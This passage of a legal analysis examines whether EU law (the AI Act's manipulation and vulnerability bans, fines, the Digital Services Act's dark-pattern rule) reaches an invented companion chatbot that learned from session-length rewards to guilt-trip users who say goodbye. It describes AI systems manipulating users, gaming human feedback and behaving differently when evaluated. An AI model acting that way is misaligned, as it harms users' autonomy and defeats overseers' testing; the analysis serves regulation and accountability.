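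The Commission considers a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws and, to some extent, less likely if it breaks them. For example, it regards the dark patterns banned by Article 25 of the Digital Services Act as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm.

### Material distortion of behaviour

A technique materially distorts behaviour when it has a substantial effect on what people do and undermines their free choice. The Commission explains that an informed decision requires understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour.

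That last item is useful to a regulator because a user who stays after a guilt trip probably doesn't know that the firm trained the model on session length, or that replies like the one she has just read tend to keep people in the app. The regulator could point to this if the firm argued that she decided with all the facts because she knew what time it was and what she had to do in the morning.

The regulator does not have to prove that the app changed anyone's behaviour. The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a practice need only be likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice clarified that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. For the AI Act, the Commission adapts this benchmark to the average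 individual within the group that the system affects.

Under the average consumer test, a regulator judges how a typical person would react, using behavioural research where it exists. The test is not statistical, so the regulator need not show that the practice affects any particular percentage of users, and the firm can't win simply by pointing out that the 4-point difference in renewals in its A/B test is small. But the firm can argue that the typical user makes the same decision about renewal either way, which seems a fairly strong argument.

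Both sides could cite the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The most effective reply made people stay six times as long as a plain farewell did, but that was only 82 seconds more. If a user of the invented app says goodbye once a night, gets such a reply 30% of the time and stays an extra 82 seconds each time, she loses about two and a half hours a year. A regulator would have trouble presenting that as a substantial effect. Its case would be stronger if it could show that some users stay much longer, or that the replies weaken their attempts to use the app less.

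The Commission allows authorities to take a specific individual's perspective when the average person's perspective is difficult or ineffective to assess. It gives the examples of highly personalised manipulation and harmful effects on particular vulnerable groups. The authority then asks whether the system can undermine that individual's autonomy, and whether significant harm has occurred or is likely.

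For chatbots, this exception may well matter more than the rule. A regulator who considered only the average user would have found little wrong with the model trained by Williams and colleagues, which gave harmful advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it. The same could happen with the invented app if it sends most of its guilt trips to the loneliest users.

### Significant harm

The AI Act does not define significant harm. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and asks authorities to judge each case on its facts. They should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how intensely, and whether it accumulates or combines with other harms. They should also consider how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally fall below the threshold,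 while injuries and sufficiently serious effects on health exceed it.

One late night is short and reversible, so the lost sleep would not count as significant harm. If a user loses an hour's sleep most nights for a year because the app keeps talking her out of leaving, the harm is frequent and cumulative, and the case for calling it significant is much stronger. The Commission gives insomnia as an example of the physical harm that can follow from the distress caused by addictive design. It also says that harm that might be less significant for adults can be significant for children, so the same lost sleep would weigh more heavily if the user were 14.

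Financial harm would be harder for the regulator to establish. If a subscription costs 60 euros a year, the 400 extra renewals in the A/B test would bring the firm 24,000 euros, but each subscriber would lose only 60. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, which suggests that small losses might add up. Yet in paragraph 91 it writes that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. By that standard, a loss of 60 euros would not be enough even if a million people suffered it. Consumer law is better suited to such losses because, as the Commission notes, it does not require significant harm.

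Psychological harm is the most natural basis for a case against a companion app. The Commission acknowledges that such harm is difficult to measure and may build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. The trial by Fang and colleagues linked heavy use to dependence but did not show that one caused the other, so a regulator would probably need evidence from the app's own heavy users, such as surveys, medical records or repeated failed attempts to quit.

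The threshold excludes a good deal of manipulation, such as guilt trips that take up only a few minutes of people's time. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the overall threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. The Forum also contrasts significant harm with the "significant effect" that triggers certain rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's main privacy law. For instance, profiling voters could have a significant effect on them without doing them significant harm.

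### A plausible causal link

The regulator has to link the invented app's manipulative goodbyes to longer or continued use, and that use to harm. The firm's A/B test is good evidence of the link to continued use. For the link to harm, the regulator may have little more than the association that Fang and colleagues found and the histories of individual users. But the Commission asks only for a plausible or reasonably likely link, and the harm need not have happened yet. Evidence too weak to prove that the app injured a particular person could therefore be enough for a regulator.

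In deciding whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission looks particularly at whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. It recommends steps such as explaining how the system works, giving users suitable controls and following good industry practice. For the invented app, an obvious step would have been to test how the model responds to goodbyes and retrain it if necessary.

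In version A, the firm did no such test, but if it released the app after the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, it could hardly claim to be surprised by manipulative goodbyes. In version B, it ignored its own tester's warning. But in both versions, the firm could argue that knowing about the goodbyes is different from foreseeing serious harm. That argument is weaker now that dependence among heavy users is a known concern.

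Companies are not responsible for harm caused by outside factors they could not reasonably foresee or control. The Commission gives the example of a person who becomes depressed because of private events unknown to the provider. Makers of companion apps will probably use this defence often, since many of their heaviest users may have been lonely or unwell before they installed the app. The defence seems weaker when the company should have expected such users, and a company that sells companionship should expect some of its customers to be lonely.

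The guidelines do not resolve whether the likelihood of rare but severe harm should be assessed for each user or for all users together, so a court would have to decide. Suppose again that the manipulative goodbyes double a one-in-10,000 risk of a serious mental health crisis, this time over a year. For any individual, the added risk is 0.01%, which few people would call reasonably likely. But if the app has a million users, the goodbyes would be expected to cause about 100 additional crises each year, and would almost certainly cause some. The Act's preventive purpose supports looking at all the users together, and point (a) expressly covers harm to groups, but the instruction to interpret the ban narrowly supports looking at the individual.

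### The Commission's two companion apps

The closest official guidance on companion apps is the Commission's discussion of two hypothetical examples. The app in paragraph 88 imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence how users feel and think. Users become emotionally dependent on it, and it encourages addiction-like behaviour. This could lead to significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour or a risk that users harm others. The app in paragraph 134 is also human-like and responds to emotions, which makes it more appealing and keeps people more engaged, but the Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm and therefore outside the ban.

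Both apps seem human, work on people's emotions and hold their attention, so these features alone don't make a companion app illegal. The difference is that the app in paragraph 134 doesn't use other manipulative or deceptive practices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment and dependence. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that makes its chatbot warmer or funnier.

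The comparison is less helpful for the invented app, which falls between the two examples. Its guilt trips and empty promises go beyond the appeal of the harmless example, but it doesn't clearly match the harmful one because nobody has shown that its users become dependent, let alone suicidal. The Commission also uses the app in paragraph 88 to illustrate psychological harm, but doesn't work through the other conditions or state that the app would break the ban. A regulator can cite the example to show that emotional dependence may lead to significant harm, but would still have to prove the dependence.

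### Age, disability and social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits someone's vulnerability, if that vulnerability comes from their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must aim to distort the person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of the vulnerability in a harmful way. The system does not have to use a manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator also does not have to show that the practice appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the vulnerability already reduces that ability.

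*Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same conditions for both bans, including a manipulative or deceptive technique. The wording of point (b) doesn't include that condition. Because the summary could mislead readers, a complaint should follow the Act.

Age is the most promising ground against the invented app, since some of its users are minors. The Commission regards everyone under 18 as a child and considers children particularly likely to form attachments to AI systems. One of its examples closely resembles a companion app. This human-like system simulates emotional responses and exploits children's vulnerabilities, fostering unhealthy attachment, manipulating how long they use it and distorting their understanding of real relationships. The Commission says this may lead to anxiety, dependence and longer-term harm to children's development.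 It also recommends a precautionary approach to vulnerable groups where the evidence is uncertain, which partly offsets its general preference for a narrow reading of the ban.

The Commission describes the design features in these examples as deliberate and distinguishes them from legitimate attempts to engage users that respect children's autonomy and safety. Even here, a firm that never asked for guilt trips would insist that they were not deliberate, which again raises the question of purpose.

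Disability includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder a person's full participation in society. A user with chronic severe depression might therefore qualify, but one who is miserable for a month after a breakup would not. A specific social or economic situation means belonging to a vulnerable group, such as an ethnic minority or people living in extreme poverty. The situation is usually fairly lasting, although the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count.

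Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b). In paragraph 109, the Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not specific to a social or economic group. This is a sensible reading of the text, but the result is awkward for companion apps because lonely people are an obvious market for them. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a). A regulator acting for a lonely adult would then have to prove that the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that the adult's ability to decide was appreciably impaired. It would not have to prove either of these for a child.

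The boundary is not completely sharp. The Commission mentions that many older people are isolated and that an AI system may exploit this to increase its influence. Point (b) might therefore protect a lonely man of 80 if his isolation and his difficulty in resisting the app are due to his age. An equally lonely man of 40 would have to rely on point (a).

If both bans seem to apply, the Commission recommends deciding by the practice's dominant aspect. When a system manipulates people regardless of their vulnerabilities, point (a) takes precedence, although the authority should still consider the special effects on vulnerable users. When the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its weaknesses, point (b) applies. If the invented app sends manipulative replies to 30% of goodbyes from users of every age, the case belongs mainly under point (a). If it sends them to minors at 50% of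 goodbyes and to adults at 25%, the argument for point (b) is stronger, especially if the model has learned to recognise younger users from their writing.

Leaving aside the question of purpose, a case about ordinary adult users would probably fail because the likely harm is too small. A case about adults who have become dependent is possible but would need much better evidence than the published studies provide. The regulator's best case would concern minors who use the app heavily, because the threshold of harm is lower for them and the Commission's example resembles the app. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the manipulative replies contributed to the harm, not just that the minors spent a lot of time on the app.

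### Enforcement and fines

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken either ban can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have not been harmed. The authority can also act on its own initiative. If the problem crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission can decide whether the practice falls under the ban, so that the same rule applies throughout the Union.

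The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now the responsible body for some chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave the office exclusive responsibility for two main groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, with exceptions for certain sectors. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as the chatbots on Instagram.

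National authorities would probably remain responsible if the firm behind the invented app adapted a general-purpose model from an unrelated company, but the AI Office would take over if the firm developed the model itself. A national authority that suspects a violation in the AI Office's area can ask the office to act, giving reasons, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, question staff and appoint outside experts. It can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and preserve relevant data. These powers could let it obtain old versions of the model and training records that an ordinary researcher would never see, and perhaps establish whether the reward for session length produced the guilt trips. However, the European Union limited the use of information gathered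 this way to the purposes of the AI Act, so a consumer authority or an injured user could not count on receiving it.

The AI Office has to send a company preliminary findings before ruling against it. The company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding instead of continuing the case. The maker of a companion app, for example, could promise to retrain its model and test the model's goodbye messages before every update. If the company later broke that promise, the office could reopen the case. The office has to publish its decisions on commitments and violations, including the companies' names and any penalties.

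The maximum fine for breaking either ban is 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so the firm behind the invented app, with a turnover of 600 million, could be fined up to 42 million. The authority must consider the circumstances of the case when setting the actual amount.

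Under Article 99(6) of the AI Act, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of the two figures, not the higher. A start-up with a turnover of 20 million euros would face a fine of at most 1.4 million. In 2026, the European Union extended this approach to small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger, but only for the Act's less severe fines. A mid-cap company with a turnover of 140 million euros could still be fined 35 million, a quarter of its annual turnover, for breaking the manipulation ban. The firm in the example is almost certainly too large to benefit from either provision.

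The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For the invented firm, the maximum would be about 82,000 euros a day. The office has five years to act, and if a violation is ongoing, that period starts only when the violation ends. Like national authorities, the office can also have a product withdrawn from the market, which a company with a single app might fear more than the fine.

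## Whether the ban reaches manipulation that nobody intended

Under point (a), a regulator can fine the firm for its app's guilt trips only if they were "purposefully" manipulative. Nobody at the firm asked for them, so the firm will argue that they had no purpose. The European Commission says a technique can be purposeful even if no person intended it. Some academics think the ban requires human intent, and the Court of Justice could still agree with them.

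### How the wording changed

The Commission's draft of April 2021, which required that a system act "in order to" distort behaviour, was also narrower in that its ban on manipulative techniques covered only subliminal ones and the harm had to be physical or psychological. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the accompanying recital mentioned intention three times. Under the recital, authorities were also not to presume intention when the distortion came from factors outside the AI system and beyond the company's control. The Commission illustrated the ban with a case of deliberate manipulation, in which AI finds the most effective frequency for an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe. A chatbot that had learned in training to guilt-trip users, without anyone intending it, would have fallen well outside this ban.

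The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, made the ban broader and harder to interpret. They added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban on subliminal techniques, and covered techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) quotes a recital from the Parliament's draft, under which a company need not intend significant harm as long as the harm results from its manipulative practices. The final Act kept both "purposefully" and "effect", but changed the Parliament's "likely" harm to "reasonably likely" harm.

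"Purposefully" describes the technique, while "effect" describes what the technique does to people's behaviour. Suppose a designer writes a line in which the companion sulks, hoping to keep users for one more minute, and some users stay until two in the morning. The technique was purposeful, and the word "effect" lets a regulator act on the resulting distortion even though the designer never wanted anyone to lose sleep. In the invented app, nobody planned the technique either, so the regulator would still have trouble showing that it was purposeful.

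It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive". The Commission treats purposefully manipulative techniques and deceptive techniques as separate types, and counts a technique as deceptive if it has the aim or the effect of deceiving people. On this reading, if the app promised to share a secret that did not exist, the regulator would not have to prove purpose. If a third of the app's manipulative replies were such promises, the regulator could base a deception case on 10% of all goodbyes and avoid the argument about purpose. The firm would answer that "purposefully" applies to both adjectives, which is a natural way to read the English. The Court of Justice would probably compare the Act's other language versions, which are equally authoritative.

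### The Commission's answer

In paragraph 69 of its guidelines, the Commission concludes that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It reasons that the Act prohibits AI systems that deploy certain techniques, so the system itself can deploy them, not only the company that designed or used it. According to the Commission, a system may learn to manipulate from data that contain many examples of manipulation, for which it cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues. A system may also "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback by manipulating people into giving it high ratings. The invented app is close to this second case.

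The ban may reach manipulation that nobody intended, because the definition of manipulative techniques in paragraph 67 covers those that "objectively aim" to undermine free choice as well as those designed to. Unlike "designed", "objectively aim" apparently does not imply a designer. Presumably, a technique objectively aims at something if a well-informed observer who looked at how it works would conclude that this was its purpose. The Commission adds that neither the company nor the system has to intend harm.

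Paragraph 73 extends the same approach to deception, which a system may learn simply because it improves performance on its task. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. A companion app could therefore pass a test of how it responds to goodbyes and still behave differently with real users.

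The Commission applies the same reasoning to the word "objective", accepting in paragraph 82 that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the company or to the system itself. It relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to explicit and implicit objectives, and reasons that an implicit objective can be manipulative even if nobody programmed it. It also distinguishes such an objective from the "intended purpose", the use the company describes in its instructions and advertising, so the company could not defend itself by pointing out that it had advertised the system for friendship.

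A system's effect could be enough to trigger the ban, even if neither the company nor the model had the objective of distorting behaviour. In paragraph 83, the Commission calls the company's intent a sufficient but not a necessary condition. Paragraph 84 gives the example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep users healthy but pushes some of them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the chatbot would fall under the ban even though the company intended none of this.

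Paragraphs 83 and 84 deal with intent to distort behaviour, so a regulator can't rely on them alone to establish that an unplanned guilt trip is a "purposefully" manipulative technique. It also needs paragraph 69, which is only a few sentences long and contains an important exception.

### Behaviour that is "merely incidental"

The Commission does not consider a technique purposeful if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company that did nothing about such a risk therefore can't rely on this exception, even if the behaviour was accidental.

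The Commission does not define "merely incidental", but it makes more sense to read "incidental" as occasional and unsystematic than as a by-product. Franklin and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. On this reading, three unconnected guilt trips in 10,000 goodbyes would be incidental, but the invented app produces about 3,000. The firm would prefer the by-product reading, since it wanted long sessions and the guilt trips were a side effect of pursuing them. But everything a model learns by gaming its feedback is a by-product of what the developers wanted, so the exception would then cancel the rule that the Commission has just set out.

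The overall rate of manipulation across users can be misleading, though. The model that Williams and colleagues trained rarely gave harmful advice overall, but it did so quite predictably with the few users who rewarded it. To decide whether manipulation is incidental, a regulator should therefore ask both how often it occurs in total and whether it occurs regularly in some recognisable situation.

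The Commission makes a similar exception for hallucinations, the unintended false statements that language models sometimes produce. These may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the company has told users about the system's limitations, has built in suitable safeguards and does not offer the system for sensitive uses such as health or education. The firm might claim that its app hallucinated the secrets it promised. That would be plausible if the false promises were scattered across all kinds of conversation, but much less so if they clustered at the moment when users try to leave.

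Both exceptions depend on safeguards, and the Commission's test for likely harm also depends on foreseeability and preventive measures. Paragraph 94 sets an objective standard based on accepted technical and scientific criteria, so sincerely failing to consider the risk does not help a firm. In paragraph 95, the Commission recommends professional diligence and industry standards as ways to reduce "unintended significant harms", which suggests that the ban is not limited to intended ones. Paragraph 96 excludes unforeseeable outside factors, which is also consistent with a test based on foreseeability.

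The Commission has therefore come close to turning the ban into a foreseeability test for unintended manipulation. A firm will seldom break the ban if it looks for manipulation and fixes what it finds, but may well do so if it never looks. The effort required to look also matters. De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps from the outside, so a firm with its own model and engineers would struggle to argue that testing how its chatbot responds to goodbyes was too much to expect.

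The test differs slightly from an ordinary foreseeability test, because a firm that took reasonable care can still fall outside the exception. Suppose the firm tests its app, retrains the model and cuts manipulative replies to users' goodbyes from 30% to 10%, but can't get them any lower. One in ten is still a pattern, so the behaviour is not incidental and the exception does not apply. The firm would have to argue under paragraph 94 that, after its efforts, significant harm was no longer reasonably likely. This requirement is sensible because the firm must show that its measures protect users from significant harm, not just that it tried.

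### The case for requiring human intent

*Beyond Accuracy* states the opposite view most clearly. It reads "purposefully" as implying an expectation of absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and the Act as linking manipulation only to human intent. Sycophancy and similar behaviour would then very probably escape the ban, since they arise from how language models generate text, not from malicious design. Krook also considers "purposefully" an exceptionally high bar, and writes that someone would have to prove intent by the chatbot's creators or users.

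These readings have obvious weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation, although the final text also names manipulative and deceptive techniques and covers their effects. It cites the guidelines on the level of harm, but its discussion of the ban doesn't address paragraph 69. Krook's summary of the article includes "objective" but leaves out "effect". Krook also cites the Parliament's draft recital to argue that the Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, which is hard to see as an exceptionally high bar.

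The firm's lawyers could make a better case for the same conclusion. Legislators added "purposefully" to "manipulative techniques", and in ordinary speech only someone with a purpose acts purposefully. The firm could accept that "effect" covers unintended distortion, as in the example of the designer who wrote the sulking companion, and still insist that the ban applies only if somebody chose the technique. On this reading, neither "purposefully" nor "effect" is redundant.

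The lawyers could also use the Parliament's recital against the Commission. The recital removed the need to intend harm, but it left open whether the manipulation itself has to be intended, since a person can intend to manipulate someone without wishing them harm. The Commission's own definition has a similar gap. In paragraph 67, the Commission explains that the company need not "also" intend to cause harm, and the lawyers would suggest that "also" implies some other intention is already present.

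The firm could be fined 42 million euros for behaviour that nobody in the company chose and, in version A, nobody knew about. People and companies are entitled to know in advance what the law will punish, and the phrase "objectively aim" gives an engineer little to check before a release. The firm could therefore ask a court to interpret the bans narrowly, as the Commission advises, and to disregard paragraph 69, since the guidelines are not binding.

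A regulator has reasonable answers to most of this. "Purposefully" still limits the ban on the Commission's reading, because it excludes manipulative replies that a system produces by chance. Lack of fair notice is also a weaker objection to a rule that excuses harm nobody could have foreseen. The firm could not know beforehand what its model would learn, but it could easily test how the finished model responded when users said goodbye. The Act also lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors that determine a fine, so some infringements can evidently be negligent. This last argument is suggestive at best, because the list applies to many of the Act's obligations, not just the ban on manipulation.

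The regulator's most persuasive argument is that requiring human intent would encourage firms not to investigate. A firm would be safest if it rewarded session length, never tested how its chatbot handled goodbyes and discouraged staff from writing anything down, because investigating would create evidence against it. Users would be just as exposed to the guilt trips either way. It would be odd to read a law meant to protect people's autonomy as encouraging this.

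The Commission's interpretation seems better as policy, but the firm's is at least as natural a reading of "purposefully". European courts give considerable weight to a law's aims, which favours the Commission. The outcome is still uncertain, so a regulator should use any evidence in the firm's records of what its staff knew, rather than rely on paragraph 69 alone.

### Finding a purpose, or doing without one

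Legal scholars have made more general proposals for the same problem, which suggest what evidence a regulator could use. One option is to ascribe the purpose to the AI system. Franklin and colleagues describe a test for this that doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind. Under the test, a system aims for an outcome through a certain action if it had other actions available, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that the action will lead to it, and gains some advantage from it.

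The invented app meets some of these conditions easily. The model could have written a plain goodbye, and it can detect from the next message whether the user stayed. Training rewarded longer sessions, and that reward counts as an advantage. Prediction is the difficult condition because the model may have learned to write guilt trips without representing their effect on people at all.

A regulator could look for indirect evidence. Suppose half of the app's goodbyes come from users who have previously stayed after a guilt trip, and half from users who have always left. If the app sends guilt trips at 45% of goodbyes in the first group and 15% in the second, its overall rate is still 30%, but it seems to use them where they work. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the users who stay may also write more affectionately, and the model may be matching their tone. The regulator could check by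 removing only the evidence that users stayed before and giving the model the same conversations again.

A learned behaviour can also have a purpose in a simpler sense. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, although no one designed it, because hearts exist today as a result of what pumping did for earlier animals. Similarly, if training made guilt trips more common because they prolonged sessions, one could say that their purpose is to prolong sessions. This gives "objectively aim" a fairly definite meaning, which could be tested by retraining the model without the reward for session length. However, this meaning doesn't fit all of the Commission's examples, since a model that copied guilt trips from novels and chat logs might use them regularly even if no reward had favoured them.

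Courts may be reluctant to attribute a purpose to an AI system. Krook notes that patent offices and courts in Europe and the United States have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor, and that a British ruling described the system as a highly sophisticated tool. On that view, only the developer or user could have a purpose. But the comparison with patent law isn't very close. Naming a machine as an inventor would give it a role that the law reserves for people, whereas the ban on manipulation places every duty and fine on the company. A court would refer to the system's purpose only to describe what the company had put on the market.

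Another option is to infer the developer's intent. The easiest evidence is what a company says about its product. Krook quotes Replika's description in an app store, which promises "an actual emotional connection", and treats that connection as something the company directly intended. A regulator could show intent much more easily if a companion company had written in an internal plan that users should find it hard to leave.

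Without such a statement, the regulator could turn to oblique intent, which covers results that a person did not want but knew were likely. Krook discusses Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent for algorithms, and an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A hunter shoots at a deer, knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II, and so he indirectly intends to kill the king. In the invented app, the firm was aiming for long sessions. Whether it indirectly intended the guilt trips depends on what it knew when it released the app.

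The choice of training target can also support an inference of intent, which is stronger the more closely the behaviour serves the target. Krook's main case is a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, which his widow blames for his death. Krook observes that the user's death would not serve the company's interest in holding his attention. Making users feel guilty when they try to leave serves that interest directly, so it is easier to connect to an engagement objective. The firm could still insist that it only wanted people to stay, but this would be hard to believe if it had specifically rewarded the model each time a user said goodbye and then kept talking.

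The remaining option is to stop looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do, which leads to much the same result as the Commission's treatment of the well-being chatbot. Krook calls this reasoning circular, because a developer then "intends" an outcome merely by being able to foresee it. Krook's objection to the wording is fair. A company that carelessly released a manipulative chatbot did something wrong, but "purposefully" is a strange word for it. It would be clearer for legislators to set out what companies have to foresee and prevent, and they have now done so for one group of AI systems.

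### The 2026 rule for intimate images and child abuse material

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

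Many image generators can produce such material although their developers never wanted them to, a problem much like unintended manipulation. The legislators addressed it in a separate paragraph, Article 5(1a). A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate the material. Even if the provider did not intend it, the provider breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the material, so an accidental image does not count against them.

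Article 5(1a) is also more specific about what a careful provider does than the Commission's guidelines on manipulation are. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating it. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

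The invented app would do badly under a test like this. Its manipulative replies can be reproduced without technical modification. If each goodbye independently has a 30% chance of getting one, a tester who says goodbye ten times will see at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The replies were also foreseeable after the study by De Freitas and colleagues, and the firm has no safeguards against them in either version.

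But Article 5(1a) applies only to the two new bans, and each side could use it in an argument about manipulation. The firm would say that legislators knew how to write a foreseeability test and chose not to write one for manipulation, so neither the Commission nor a court should invent one. The regulator would reply that Article 5(1a) narrows the new bans, which refer simply to a system that "generates" certain material. Legislators evidently thought this wording might catch providers who never intended their systems to generate it. If so, a ban on a system that "deploys" manipulative techniques should also reach providers who didn't intend the manipulation. The regulator's argument is slightly weaker because the new bans never contained the word "purposefully".

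The test would also be harder to apply to manipulation. A reviewer or an automated filter can often recognise a prohibited image on its own, whereas a sentence such as "I'll miss you" can be kind or manipulative depending on the conversation. The behaviour is also harder to reproduce if the model manipulates only particular people. If it manipulates 2% of users, a tester who looks at conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them. A version of Article 5(1a) for manipulation would therefore have to require tests with the kinds of users who are most at risk.

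### Deciding versions A and B

The table shows whether the app's guilt trips would count as a "purposefully" manipulative technique under each reading. A regulator would still have to prove material distortion and significant harm.

| What makes a technique "purposeful" | Version A: nobody noticed | Version B: released after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wanted to manipulate users | No | Probably not |
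| The firm knew that manipulation was likely | No | Probably yes |
| The system itself aims to keep users through guilt | Depends on tests of the model | Depends on tests of the model |
| The Commission's guidelines | Probably yes | Yes |
| A test like Article 5(1a), if it applied to manipulation | Probably yes | Yes |

On the strictest reading, it is unclear whether the ban covers Version B, because the firm could have known about the guilt trips without wanting them. It may have ignored the tester because it was in a hurry. If an internal message showed that managers kept the guilt-tripping goodbyes because they helped renewals, the ban would apply. Evidence of why the firm released Version B is therefore almost as useful to a regulator as the tester's warning.

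The tester's specific mention of the goodbyes also matters. A vague remark that the model seemed clingy would be much weaker evidence of intent, though it might still show that the firm should have investigated.

In Version A, if a court rejects paragraph 69 and requires human intent, the regulator has no case about the guilt trips under point (a), however many users they affect. If the court accepts the paragraph, the firm's ignorance is no defence, because guilt trips at this rate are not incidental and the firm took no measures against them. The release date could still matter to the question of harm, because a firm that released the app before De Freitas and colleagues published their audit could more plausibly say it did not foresee the danger.

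When tests of the model settle the matter, the result is the same for both versions because the model is the same. The main attraction of ascribing purpose to the system is that a firm can't escape the ban by remaining ignorant, but the main drawback is that this approach doesn't distinguish a firm that overlooked a problem from one that knew about it. The authority could still make that distinction when it sets the fine.

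For minors, the regulator may be able to avoid the word, since it does not appear in point (b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Commission confirms that point (b) does not necessarily require intent either. The firm could still argue that it never "exploited" anyone, and the Commission's discussion of biased systems gives that argument some support. According to the Commission, a system that inadvertently disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their situation. But it says companies should count as exploiting those people if they know about unlawful discrimination and the serious harm it is likely to cause, and fail to correct it.

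If a court applied the same reasoning to children, version B would be at serious risk of breaching the ban, provided the firm also knew that the guilt trips were likely to cause young users significant harm. The outcome for version A would be less certain. The firm could compare its guilt trips to inadvertent bias, while the regulator would cite the Commission's definition of exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability. The regulator would have a considerably stronger case if the model sent more guilt trips to users who wrote like children, because it would then be responding to their age.

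## European rules on dark patterns and unfair commercial practices

Two older European laws, the Digital Services Act and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, might apply to the invented app's goodbyes without proof of significant harm. The AI Act's ban requires that proof, which makes it hard to enforce. Neither older law requires proof of intent to manipulate. The directive matters more for most companion apps because the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns applies to fewer companies than its wording suggests.

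### What Article 25 forbids

Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under Article 25(3), the European Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, such as making one option more prominent than another, repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A companion chatbot that begs a user to stay after she says goodbye is doing something close to the second practice.

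The article doesn't use "purposefully" or any similar word. Recital 67 describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A recital can't add a rule that the articles lack, but courts use recitals to interpret them, and this one fits the text well. The article also covers interfaces that "otherwise" distort decisions, so the firm would gain little by arguing that only someone with an intention can "manipulate". Versions A and B of the app are therefore equally exposed to liability.

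The recital also refers to decisions with negative consequences for users, but it sets no minimum severity. An hour of lost sleep could therefore be enough, although it is unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act.

### Which chatbots count as online platforms

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and, at their request, makes it available to the public. An app that offers only private conversations with a companion probably doesn't meet this definition, because nobody else sees those conversations. Article 25 therefore probably doesn't bind such an app, including the invented one as described so far.

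Apps that let users publish characters are different, because a user who writes a jealous boyfriend character and shares it with every other user is making information available to the public through the app. The company might argue that its character library is a minor and purely ancillary feature, which the definition excludes, but that is hard to defend if most people use the app for characters that others wrote. The Act exempts small companies from Article 25, but a firm with a turnover of 600 million euros is far too large to qualify.

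A chatbot inside a social network is the easiest case for a regulator. Instagram is an online platform, and its chatbots appear in the same app. Meta could still argue that private chats with an AI are a separate service. The Commission made a similar division in January 2026, when it designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because of its Channels, which broadcast to the public, but excluded private messaging.

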